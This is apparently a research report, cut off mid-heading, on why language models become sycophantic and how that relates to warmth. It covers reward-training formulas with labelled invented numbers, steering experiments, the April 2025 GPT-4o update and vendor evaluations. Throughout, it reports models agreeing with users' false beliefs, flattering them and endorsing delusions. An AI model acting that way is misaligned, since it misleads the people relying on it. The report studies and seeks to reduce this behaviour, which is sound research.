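Now let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's mistaken belief and 0 if it doesn't. (In the formula for total reward near the start, A stood for accuracy.) The trained model's average rate of agreement is

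E[A] = Σ A(y) π₀(y) exp(k r(y)) / Σ π₀(y) exp(k r(y)).

Differentiating this with respect to k gives

dE[A]/dk = E[A r] − E[A] E[r] = Cov(A, r).

When replies that agree with the user tend to earn higher rewards than other replies, the covariance between agreement and reward is positive, and stronger training produces more agreement, even if nobody meant to reward it.

Suppose that the reward depends on warmth (W), agreement (A) and truth (T), so that r = aW + bA + cT. The weights a, b and c say how much each one counts. Then

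Cov(A, r) = a Cov(W, A) + b Var(A) + c Cov(T, A).

Each term corresponds to one of the possible sources of the link.

| Term | What it measures | Where it mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a Cov(W, A) | Agreement that rises because warm replies tend to agree | Text, through the habits of the starting model |
| b Var(A) | Agreement that rises because raters like it | Raters |
| c Cov(T, A) | Agreement that changes because the reward favours truth | The developer, who decides how much truth counts |

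This division is imperfect. Raters and developers both influence how much warmth counts, and the starting model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning by this stage, so its behavior doesn't come only from human writing. But the formula does separate two easily confused ways that raters can increase sycophancy. They can reward agreement because they like it, or they can reward warmth when the model's warm replies happen to agree more. Only the second way depends on a link between warmth and agreement in the model.

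The truth term reduces sycophancy only when the user is wrong. If every reply to a mistaken user either agrees or gives the right answer, then T = 1 − A, and Cov(T, A) equals −Var(A). The last two terms then combine into (b − c) Var(A), so rewarding truth offsets a preference for agreement. When the user is right, agreeing is also truthful, so the same reward increases agreement. Rewarding truth is therefore safer than penalizing all agreement.

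### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers mistaken users warmly half the time, agrees with them half the time, and does both in 30% of its replies.

| | Agrees | Corrects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| **Not warm** | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the traits were independent, they would occur together in 25% of replies, so Cov(W, A) = 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured them in a real model.

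Now train the model with a reward of 1 for warmth and nothing for agreement or truth (a = 1, b = c = 0 and β = 1). Each warm reply becomes e ≈ 2.718 times as likely relative to the others. Warmth rises from 0.50 to 0.731, and agreement becomes

(0.30e + 0.20) / (0.50e + 0.50) ≈ 0.546.

Agreement rose by 4.6 percentage points even though it was not part of the reward. If warmth and agreement had been independent at the start, agreement would have stayed at 0.50.

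This training makes warm replies more common but does not change how often they agree. Warm replies agree 60% of the time both before and after training, compared with 40% for other replies. Rewarding warmth in this way therefore cannot raise overall agreement above 60%, however strong the reward. The coupling ratio is 4.6 points over 0.231, or 20 points per unit of warmth, which equals the gap between 60% and 40%.

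Even a slight preference for agreement among raters could raise agreement as much as a strong preference for warmth. In this example, Var(A) is 0.25, five times Cov(W, A), so at the start of training a reward of 0.2 for agreement raises agreement as fast as a reward of 1 for warmth. Adding that agreement reward to the warmth reward would raise agreement to about 0.595.

The developer can prevent the original rise in agreement by subtracting about 0.185 from the reward for each reply that agrees with a mistaken user. Agreement returns to 0.50, and warmth drops only slightly, from 0.731 to 0.724. Since every reply here either agrees or corrects, adding 0.185 to the reward for each reply that corrects the user would have the same effect.

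The penalty corrects the overall rate of agreement but doesn't remove its link to warmth. Warm replies still agree with the user 55% of the time, compared with 36% for other replies, so they are more likely to be sycophantic. Another round of training for warmth would raise agreement again unless the developer adjusted the penalty.

### Real reward models sometimes favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the same relationship in a more general form. (Their β is the strength of training, which this report writes as 1/β.) For weak training, the change in agreement is approximately the strength times the covariance between agreement and reward. They also give an exact version for training of any strength, which replaces the reward with its exponential. The exponential gives the highest rewards far more weight, so a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy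 even if agreeing replies score lower on average.

The formula also implies that the same preference for agreement changes a confident model more slowly at first. If the starting model agrees with a mistaken user only 2% of the time, Var(A) is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time, so it initially changes about a thirteenth as fast.

They then trace the reward back to the raters. Only comparisons between a reply that agrees and one that corrects can teach a reward model to prefer agreement. The result depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, not simply on how often they prefer it. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine such comparisons, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, perhaps because agreeing there would be dangerous. They prefer agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are (9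 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10 ≈ −0.09, so the reward model would give corrections the higher average score.

To test real reward models, the team took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or an objection to a previous answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

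These differences predicted how selecting for reward would change sycophancy. The team sampled several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell where correction scored higher. A model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

The same result means that correction received a higher reward than agreement on most prompts. Human preferences, as these reward models have learned them, do not generally favour false agreement on factual questions, but they favour it often enough to cause trouble, particularly if a developer looks only at the average.

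The experiment also can't distinguish a preference for agreement from a preference for warmth, because the team did not measure how warm the replies were. In the invented example, agreeing replies get an average reward 0.2 higher than corrections because more of them are warm, even though agreement itself adds nothing. Warmth could also explain some of the preference that Shapira and colleagues found. Researchers could test this by scoring pairs of replies that are equally warm but reach different conclusions.

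Preference training can also increase sycophancy without any human raters. In the experiment by Blank and colleagues, much of the increase came from pairs of responses where the winner depended only on which model wrote each one. A rise in sycophancy after preference training therefore doesn't by itself show that human raters caused it.

### How a developer could correct the reward

Shapira and colleagues prove that an agreement penalty of the right size changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping it no more sycophantic than the starting model. In the notation used here, the penalty for a given prompt is

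λ = β log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative. Here m₁ is the starting model's average of exp(r/β) over replies that agree, and m₀ is the same average over replies that correct the user. In the example above, m₁ = 0.6e + 0.4 ≈ 2.03 and m₀ = 0.4e + 0.6 ≈ 1.69, which gives the penalty of 0.185.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They have not yet tested whether their version preserves more of a model's other abilities than cruder methods do. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward, which made the highest-scoring responses less sycophantic.

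This penalty is hard to apply in practice because the developer has to recognize sycophancy during training, which requires knowing which users are wrong and reliably detecting when the model agrees with them. A model trained to score well may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, such as leaving out inconvenient facts. The penalty also guarantees only that preference training won't make the model more sycophantic than it was at the start, so it won't remove sycophancy that supervised fine-tuning has already introduced.

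Developers could also change the comparisons that raters see. If the agreeing reply in most pairs is also the warmer one, a reward model is unlikely to learn which quality raters preferred. Pairs of equally warm replies, one agreeing and one correcting, would isolate the effect of agreement on raters' choices. If raters who had checked the facts mostly chose the warm correction, the reward model could learn to reward warmth without rewarding false agreement.

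### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings contributing to sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, so it probably amplified the problem.

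In the formula, the new signal probably raised the reward for agreement, while the weaker main signal reduced the pressure against it. The raters were also the people the model was agreeing with, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy in that situation. But OpenAI has not published the weights it used, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment. It also says that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so the ratings may not have caused the problem by themselves.

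OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem before launch. Its automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. If people prefer a model that agrees with them, sycophancy will look like an improvement in a test of user preference. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update based on the user results.

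The company finished releasing the update on April 25. It changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the effects and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user tests look good.

The GPT-4o incident supports both explanations in part. Real users' approval probably helped push the model towards sycophancy, and any company that trains on such approval will face the same pressure. But OpenAI had the same kind of users when it released earlier versions of GPT-4o, and its main reward signal had kept sycophancy lower in those versions. The incident provides less evidence about warmth. Some testers noticed a change in tone, but OpenAI published no measurements of warmth or sycophancy before and after the update, so nobody outside the company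 can calculate how closely the two moved together.

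## Are warmth and agreement separate inside the model?

Warmth and agreement seem to be distinct inside the models tested so far, but they are not independent. In three models, strengthening the internal signal for positive emotions such as love or happiness increased sycophancy, while results in a fourth were mixed. Researchers have also partly separated the two traits by changing both at once. All of these models had already been trained as assistants, so we can't tell from these results when the link formed.

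### How researchers steer a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Researchers find the direction for a trait much as Yang and colleagues found theirs for sycophancy, by subtracting one average from another:

v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it).

Suppose the list had only two numbers, and that they averaged (5, 2) for warm replies and (1, 1) for cold ones. The warmth direction would be (4, 1). To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this vector to its activations h while it writes:

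h′ = h + αv.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so it avoids the damage fine-tuning can do, but very strong steering makes the model produce nonsense.

Researchers also compare the directions of different traits using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If the warmth and sycophancy directions had a similarity of 0.5, moving the activations 10 units along the warmth direction would also move them 5 units along the sycophancy direction. At a similarity of 0, it would not move them along the sycophancy direction.

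Perpendicular directions can still affect the same behaviour, because later layers may turn one signal into the other. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with ready-made directions for three critical roles (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate). These directions were nearly perpendicular to one built specifically for sycophancy, with similarities between −0.17 and 0.17. Yet on average they weakened the preference for sycophantic answers 68% as much as the sycophancy direction did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B, though random directions also had some effect in Qwen. The angle between warmth and sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about whether they are coupled, and steering one while measuring the other is a better test.

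### False agreement and praise can be changed separately

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, ran such a test on three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used simple arithmetic and factual statements, such as a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time when the user stated no belief.

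In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a user's correct answer and agreeing with an incorrect one were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, so the model represented the two kinds of agreement differently, even though both replies repeat the user's answer. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

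The team then steered three models along each direction. The table gives the average change in the targeted behaviour, then the largest average change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 16.6 pp, 1.0 pp | 10.4 pp, 1.5 pp | 7.1 pp, 0.6 pp |
| True agreement | 8.7 pp, 0.4 pp | 4.1 pp, 0.2 pp | 7.6 pp, 2.2 pp |
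| Praise | 9.3 pp, 0.4 pp | 3.9 pp, 0.0 pp | 38.8 pp, 7.9 pp |

The separation is clear in the Qwen models. It is less complete in Llama, where steering praise changed one of the two kinds of agreement by about 8 points, roughly as much as steering agreement directly did. However, that was a side effect of a very large change in praise.

The result also held on harder questions. On a version of TruthfulQA, Qwen3-30B agreed with users' misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering against false agreement lowered that rate by 4.5 points, while steering praise in either direction changed it by only 0.2 points.

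Other work has found it harder to isolate false agreement. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction meant to capture sycophancy instead captured agreement in general, so suppressing it also made the model agree less with correct statements. The model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the prompt had a casual framing, 5% when it had a neutral one and 2% when it had an expert one. A gap this large suggests that the style of a conversation can largely determine whether a model is sycophantic, although casual and expert prompts differ in more than friendliness.

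The results on praise apply only partly to warmth. The praise in the Vennemeyer experiment was deliberately excessive, such as calling a math professor brilliant for a simple subtraction. A warm reply may contain no praise, and the experiment didn't test emotional validation, which is much closer to warmth. The results make it less likely that everything pleasant in a model's replies comes from one internal source, but they don't rule out a link between agreement and care.

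### Steering Claude towards love makes it more sycophantic

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to testing warmth itself in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to 171 emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged its activations over those stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

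They then steered the model in conversations where it could either hold its position or give in to the user. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction increased sycophancy. Subtracting any of them reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher, meaning needlessly critical or negative.

In one example, a user is frightened because they believe their paintings predict disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explains why coincidences can look like predictions and adds that the fear is real and worth addressing. With the "loving" direction added, it treats the paintings as a gift and encourages the user to paint hopeful scenes instead. With that direction subtracted, it rejects the belief more bluntly than usual.

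This is good evidence that positive emotion and sycophancy are coupled in Claude, because steering changed the emotion directly, without warm training examples that might have contained hidden agreement. But the effect is not specific to warmth, since steering with "calm" had the same effect, and a person can be calm without being friendly. The team scored the replies for sycophancy and harshness but not warmth, so the experiment doesn't give a coupling ratio.

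Amplifying the "loving" signal increases sycophancy, but at its normal strength the signal is also present when Claude disagrees with someone. In a separate test with eight prompts, it rose just before Claude replied to each one. The prompts included a user ignoring chest pains, one who had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and one planning to drive through the night without sleep. Claude warned all three.

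### The harshness trade-off is not universal

*The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats part of this experiment with Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. It uses 100 prompts containing delusions, bad business ideas, pseudoscience and similar claims. Another language model judges whether each reply endorses the claim and, separately, whether its tone is warm, neutral or harsh.

Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's replies and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Steering towards a blend of "happy", "loving" and "proud" made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Steering strongly away from it made Qwen harsher, but Gemma never became harsh. The link from positive emotion to sycophancy has now appeared in models from three companies, but whether suppressing that emotion makes a model harsher seems to depend on the model.

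The post also tests whether a wish for approval explains the link. A direction built from approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. This direction overlapped heavily with positive emotion, so the next step was to remove the overlap. If p is the positive-emotion direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the approval direction, the remainder is

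c − (c · p)p,

which is perpendicular to p. Steering along the remainder no longer increased sycophancy. In the reverse test, positive emotion still increased it after the approval component had been removed.

In these two models, positive emotion seems to matter more than a desire to please. This is some evidence against the idea that warm characters agree only because they also tend to be accommodating. But subtraction can leave a direction that no longer represents "approval-seeking" in the ordinary sense.

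Replies stayed warm when the model was steered along the remainder, and the post presents this steering as a possible way to reduce sycophancy without making a model cold. The benefit in Qwen looks small, because sycophancy was about 18% with this steering and about 20% without any.

### Pleasantness or intensity?

Emotions such as love and happiness are more pleasant than a neutral state and can be more intense. Psychologists call these two dimensions valence and arousal. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They derived directions for 27 emotions from about 211,000 labelled texts, then found the combinations of these directions that best matched the model's own ratings of each emotion's valence and arousal.

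They measured sycophancy in Llama 3.1-8B with multiple-choice opinion questions like those Shi and colleagues used. Arousal had the more consistent effect. On political questions, the model agreed with the user 78% of the time without steering, 61% with lower arousal and 84% with higher arousal. On philosophy questions, agreement ranged only from 65% to 71%.

Valence had a less consistent effect. Making the model's state less pleasant cut agreement on the political questions from 78% to 47%, which fits the results for Claude. Some of this drop may be confusion, since a model choosing at random between two answers would score about 50%. But on questions about language-technology research, agreement fell from 97% to 91% with lower valence and to 85% with higher valence. The 12-point drop with higher valence is unexplained, since a starting score of 97% only limits how far agreement can rise.

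These results do not easily fit a simple rule that warmer feelings produce more agreement. Calm, a low-arousal emotion, made Claude more sycophantic, while lower arousal made Llama less sycophantic. The results can't be compared directly because Claude was writing replies to people who pushed back, while Llama was choosing answers to opinion questions. The effect of an emotion may depend on the model, the task or both.

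Sun and colleagues suggest that emotional steering works through word choice. Words that typically begin a refusal, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie in a different emotional region from "sure", "yes" and "here". Steering makes one group more likely, and the rest of the reply follows from how it began. When the team tested this on requests for harmful content, freezing the model's scores for 21 telltale words at their initial values reduced refusals from 86.5% to 26%. Freezing the scores for 21 random words had no effect.

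They did not run this test on sycophancy, and their sycophancy questions only asked the model to pick an option, so opening words could have played little part. In ordinary conversation, though, a reply that opens with "I love that you're thinking about this" may continue more naturally with agreement than with a correction. If warmth leads to sycophancy this way, the link is a habit of phrasing, and training on replies that open warmly and then disagree should weaken it.

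### Steering warmth and sycophancy together

In the most direct experiment, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built one direction for warmth and another for sycophancy, and used them to steer Llama 2 7B Chat (*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*). They gave the model questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the trait being measured. The table gives the share of questions on which the model preferred that answer.

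| Steering | Sycophantic answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both, using the ordinary method | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, after separating the directions | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Adding warmth did not increase sycophancy, but this is weak evidence that the coupling is about zero. Warmth rose by only 4.5 points, too little for a reliable ratio, and the team notes that sycophancy was already near its maximum. The model is old and small and agrees with users 85% of the time, which makes an increase hard to detect.

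The link was obvious in reverse, as reducing sycophancy by 39 points also reduced warmth by 35. Adding warmth at the same time barely helped, because the two traits' directions in the model's activations overlap and the adjustments partly cancelled out. The team then switched to coordinates that gave each trait its own axis, so they could set one without shifting the other. This raised warmth from 30% to 43% with no increase in sycophancy.

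About two fifths of the lost warmth came back, so some of the apparent link was only interference between overlapping directions. The rest did not come back, even though the researchers were pushing the model to be warmer. They describe this remainder as partly "intrinsically tied" to sycophancy, but they tested one finished model, and training could have created the tie at any stage. The warm answers, which came from other language models, may also have contained some agreement.

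The team also gives an example in which a user who feels low wants to cheer themselves up with ice cream. When the researchers add sycophancy and remove warmth, the model simply approves. When they do the reverse, it is sympathetic but mentions the drawbacks and suggests something healthier. These replies correspond to the cold agreement and warm correction in the flat-Earth example, and both came from the same model without retraining.

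### Building sycophancy from personality traits

If models link warmth with agreement because they have learned about human characters, sycophancy might be a combination of simpler personality traits. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) propose several combinations, including one that adds flexibility to sentimentality and subtracts curiosity. They predict that adding this combined direction to a model would make it agree more, especially with emotional statements.

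The paper does not test that prediction. It measures the similarity between a sycophancy direction and the directions for six broad traits, in four models with at most 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion and had little or no similarity to emotionality, the trait that includes sentimentality. This is early evidence against the example above, although a broad trait can hide differences among its parts. Similarity is also weak evidence of cause, as the results for the Skeptic and Judge roles show.

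In *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), the same three researchers defined three forms of sycophancy, driven by warmth, by a desire for approval and by fear of conflict. They used system prompts to make one model, Gemma-2-9B, act out each form in 948 situations. The replies were hard to tell apart, and a classifier that read only the text identified the form 57.8% of the time. But the model's activations separated the forms perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

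Each form had its own system prompt, so the perfect separation could simply reflect the different instructions in the activations. The team therefore also used situations that created the pressure without such a prompt, and could still distinguish the forms with 96.7% accuracy. Differences in how those situations were worded may explain some of that accuracy.

Adding eight directions for warmth-driven sycophancy to a neutral run reproduced 86% of the change in behaviour that the full prompt caused. The figure was 98% for approval-seeking and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the directions from a sycophantic run changed the model's predictions very little, so the model evidently had other ways to produce the same behaviour. The prediction that steering can turn one form of sycophancy into another remains untested.

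All three forms shared a main sycophancy direction and differed mostly in smaller details. This leaves the question about warmth open because the warmth-driven form was sycophantic by definition. Its recipe combined gentleness with flexibility, dependence on others and a lack of caution. To find out what warmth contributes, the team would need to test a gentle character who isn't especially flexible or dependent.

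The conflict-avoiding form accounted for 85% of the nearest neighbours of the neutral version of the model. This suggests that this assistant's ordinary agreeableness has more to do with avoiding conflict than with care, which fits the earlier distinction between politeness and compassion. But steering towards peaceable roles has not reliably produced agreement. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 27B towards a Peacekeeper, a Pacifist and a Collaborator, sycophancy barely changed.

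### Does the link exist before assistant training?

Researchers can show that warmth and sycophancy can be separated by steering a model to be less sycophantic while keeping it warm. If steering a model to be warmer also makes it more sycophantic, the two traits are linked by default in that model. These findings are compatible, and together they fit the middle position between the intrinsic and artifact explanations.

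Neither conclusion shows when the link formed. All the models steered in these experiments had already been trained as assistants, and some of that training may have rewarded warm agreement. *The Geometry of Yes* favours the explanation that assistant training ties a positive tone to giving way in disagreements, but its experiments don't test this.

In a partial comparison with a base model, Sofroniew and colleagues measured the same emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after assistant training. The patterns were broadly similar, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. They conclude that the model largely inherits its emotion concepts from pretraining. Later training made the assistant more reflective and gloomy, less exuberant, and blunter in its replies to flattery.

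A model can learn a concept before that concept affects its behavior, though. Claude may have learned what love is from human writing, and only later learned from people's ratings that a loving assistant doesn't contradict anyone. Similarly, Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that a sycophancy direction forms very early in pretraining doesn't establish when that direction starts to affect behavior.

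Steering the base model would help close this gap. Researchers could give it a transcript in which one person states a false belief, add a warmth direction while it writes the other person's reply, and count how often it corrects the belief. They could then repeat the test on the finished assistant. If warmth reduced corrections by a similar amount in both models, the link would predate assistant training, but if it reduced them only in the assistant, later training would be responsible. The base model would need to have been trained on a corpus with little chatbot text or instruction data.

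## Are some models warm without being sycophantic?

Some released models seem fairly warm without being very sycophantic, and newer versions are often less sycophantic with no obvious loss of warmth. The evidence is limited, though, because developers seldom publish scores for both traits. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which tests its own Claude models and usually has another Claude model grade them.

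### What one warm and candid model would prove

As noted near the start, one clearly warm model that reliably corrects its users would refute the strict intrinsic claim but not a default link. The default could survive because a finished model also reflects whatever its developer did to reduce sycophancy. As a rough sketch, suppose that

S = s₀ + (coupling × W) − D,

where S is a model's sycophancy, W is its warmth, s₀ is a starting level, and D is how much the developer's other training reduces sycophancy. With the coupling of 25 points per unit from the earlier example, raising warmth from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 10 points of sycophancy. If the developer then removes 15 points by other means, the warmer model ends up 5 points less sycophantic than before, even though the default link was there all along.

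The same problem affects comparisons across many models. If they all had the same starting level, the slope of a line through their scores would be

slope = coupling − Cov(D, W) / Var(W).

If the companies with the warmest models also do the most to reduce sycophancy, the slope of sycophancy against warmth across models will be smaller than the actual link between the two traits, and could be negative. Comparing two versions of one model helps a little, since fewer things differ between them.

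### OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer

In August 2025, a few months after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. OpenAI said it would add touches like "Good question" and "Great start", and that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*).

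If that is right, OpenAI made the model warmer without making it more sycophantic. But OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it had changed the model, how much warmer the model had become or what the tests measured. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* describes the result as no increase in flattery, which is different from false agreement.

OpenAI also called the changes subtle, so any effect on sycophancy should be small even if the traits are linked. If warmth rose by 0.04 and each unit of warmth added 25 percentage points of sycophancy, sycophancy would rise by one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 21%, OpenAI would need about 25,000 replies from each version. A smaller test could easily miss that rise.

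OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the company's model testing, compares the default ChatGPT model of August 15 with an October 3 update. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to make the update respond with care to people in distress. In conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27% to 93%. The addendum doesn't score either version for sycophancy or warmth.

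This suggests that a developer can train for care and for safer handling of delusions at the same time. The size of the gain is less informative, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%, but SimpleQA doesn't measure whether a model agrees with users.

### The Claude 4.5 models had mixed results

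In December 2025, Anthropic published two sycophancy tests of its Claude 4.5 models, and the results appear to conflict. In the first, one Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the replies. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions.

The second test used real conversations that users had shared with Anthropic. The company gave each model part of a conversation, including replies from an earlier Claude model, and had it continue as though it had written those replies. This technique, called prefilling, makes it harder for a model to change direction. Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%.

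Anthropic did not choose the conversations for having bad earlier replies, so some probably contained little to correct. That could explain why all three rates are low, but not why they differ so much. Anthropic attributes the results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus.

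The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic published no warmth scores with it, and the same results could come from a trade-off that doesn't involve warmth. Any model, warm or cold, that objects more readily will correct more users who are wrong and also contradict more users who are right. If Haiku annoyed people by objecting when they were right, Anthropic could reduce the annoyance by making it better at recognizing when users are wrong, without changing its tone.

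Opus 4.5 was also much better at changing direction in a different test. When Anthropic prefilled conversations in which users had expressed mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Opus 4.1. In simulated conversations on suicide and self-harm, the rates were 86%, 78% and 56%. Anthropic thinks part of the improvement comes from acknowledging users' beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them, which is close to the warm correction in the flat-Earth example. So Opus 4.5 could depart from an earlier Claude's replies when a situation called for care. Its low score on the sycophancy test may have more to do with what it had learned to treat as worth correcting than with an inability to change direction.

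### Sycophancy in requests for personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in ordinary use. The team took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model then judged whether Claude had pushed back where needed, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoken frankly.

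It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 38% for conversations about spirituality and 25% for those about relationships. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. In them, Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

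Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, versus an average of 15% on other topics, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18% of the time). But the extra pushback explains very little of the gap in sycophancy. If those rates applied to every topic, raising pushback from 15% to 21% of conversations would add only about half a percentage point to the sycophancy rate, so something else about relationship advice must matter more. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder to stay neutral when a user pushes back and has told only one side of the story. The study doesn't test this explanation by varying how empathetic Claude is.

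To reduce the problem, the team built artificial scenarios about relationships from the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophantic replies, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The grades in this step therefore did not depend on whether users enjoyed the replies.

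The team then prefilled newer models with real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and was also less sycophantic on other topics. In one case, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

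Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things changed between versions and it had no control model. The choice of conversations may also have favoured Opus 4.7 if some of the original failures came from Opus 4.6. The study reports no measure of warmth, and a blunt, unfriendly model could do well under the study's definition of sycophancy, so the results alone don't show whether Opus 4.7 improved by becoming colder.

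### Did Opus 4.7 become colder?

A second study, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), partly answers this question. Researchers labelled the values, such as encouragement, accuracy and accommodation, that Claude expressed in 309,815 conversations. They then reduced these values to four scales based on which ones tended to appear together. One scale runs from warmth to rigor and another from deference (accommodating what the user wants) to caution.

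The table shows each model's average position in standard deviations, after controlling for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Positive numbers mean more warmth or more deference.

| Model | Warmth (+) or rigor (−) | Deference (+) or caution (−) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.17 | +0.14 |
| Opus 4.6 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| Opus 4.7 | about −0.07 (inferred) | −0.24 |

The inferred figure assumes that the three models' positions add up to roughly zero, as they do for deference. They should, because the models contributed equal numbers of conversations and each position is a distance from the overall average. On these numbers, deference fell by 0.33 standard deviations between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 while warmth hardly changed, which would be good evidence that the two can change separately. However, according to the study's text, Opus 4.7 leaned furthest towards rigor of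 the three. That doesn't fit the published position of Opus 4.6, so the comparison of warmth is uncertain.

Sonnet 4.6 was both the warmest and the most deferential model, and it often affirmed users' ideas and work. The differences between models are small compared with the variation between conversations. If warmth follows a bell curve, a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be warmer than a random Opus 4.6 one about 58% of the time.

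The warmth scale also can't identify a model that is both warm and candid. It has warmth at one end and rigor at the other, so a model that often showed both would land in the middle, along with one that showed neither. The team chose this arrangement because Claude's warm replies were less often rigorous. That suggests a mild trade-off in everyday use, though a reply can be accurate without stressing accuracy.

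The differences between languages follow a similar pattern. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most deference in Arabic, while its English replies were the most cautious and among the most rigorous. The same models produced the replies in every language, so differences between models can't explain the pattern, but differences in training data or conversational norms could. Warmth also varied much more between languages than deference did.

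The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes two limits on the whole analysis. The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after the controls, and Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels.

### One audit scores both traits

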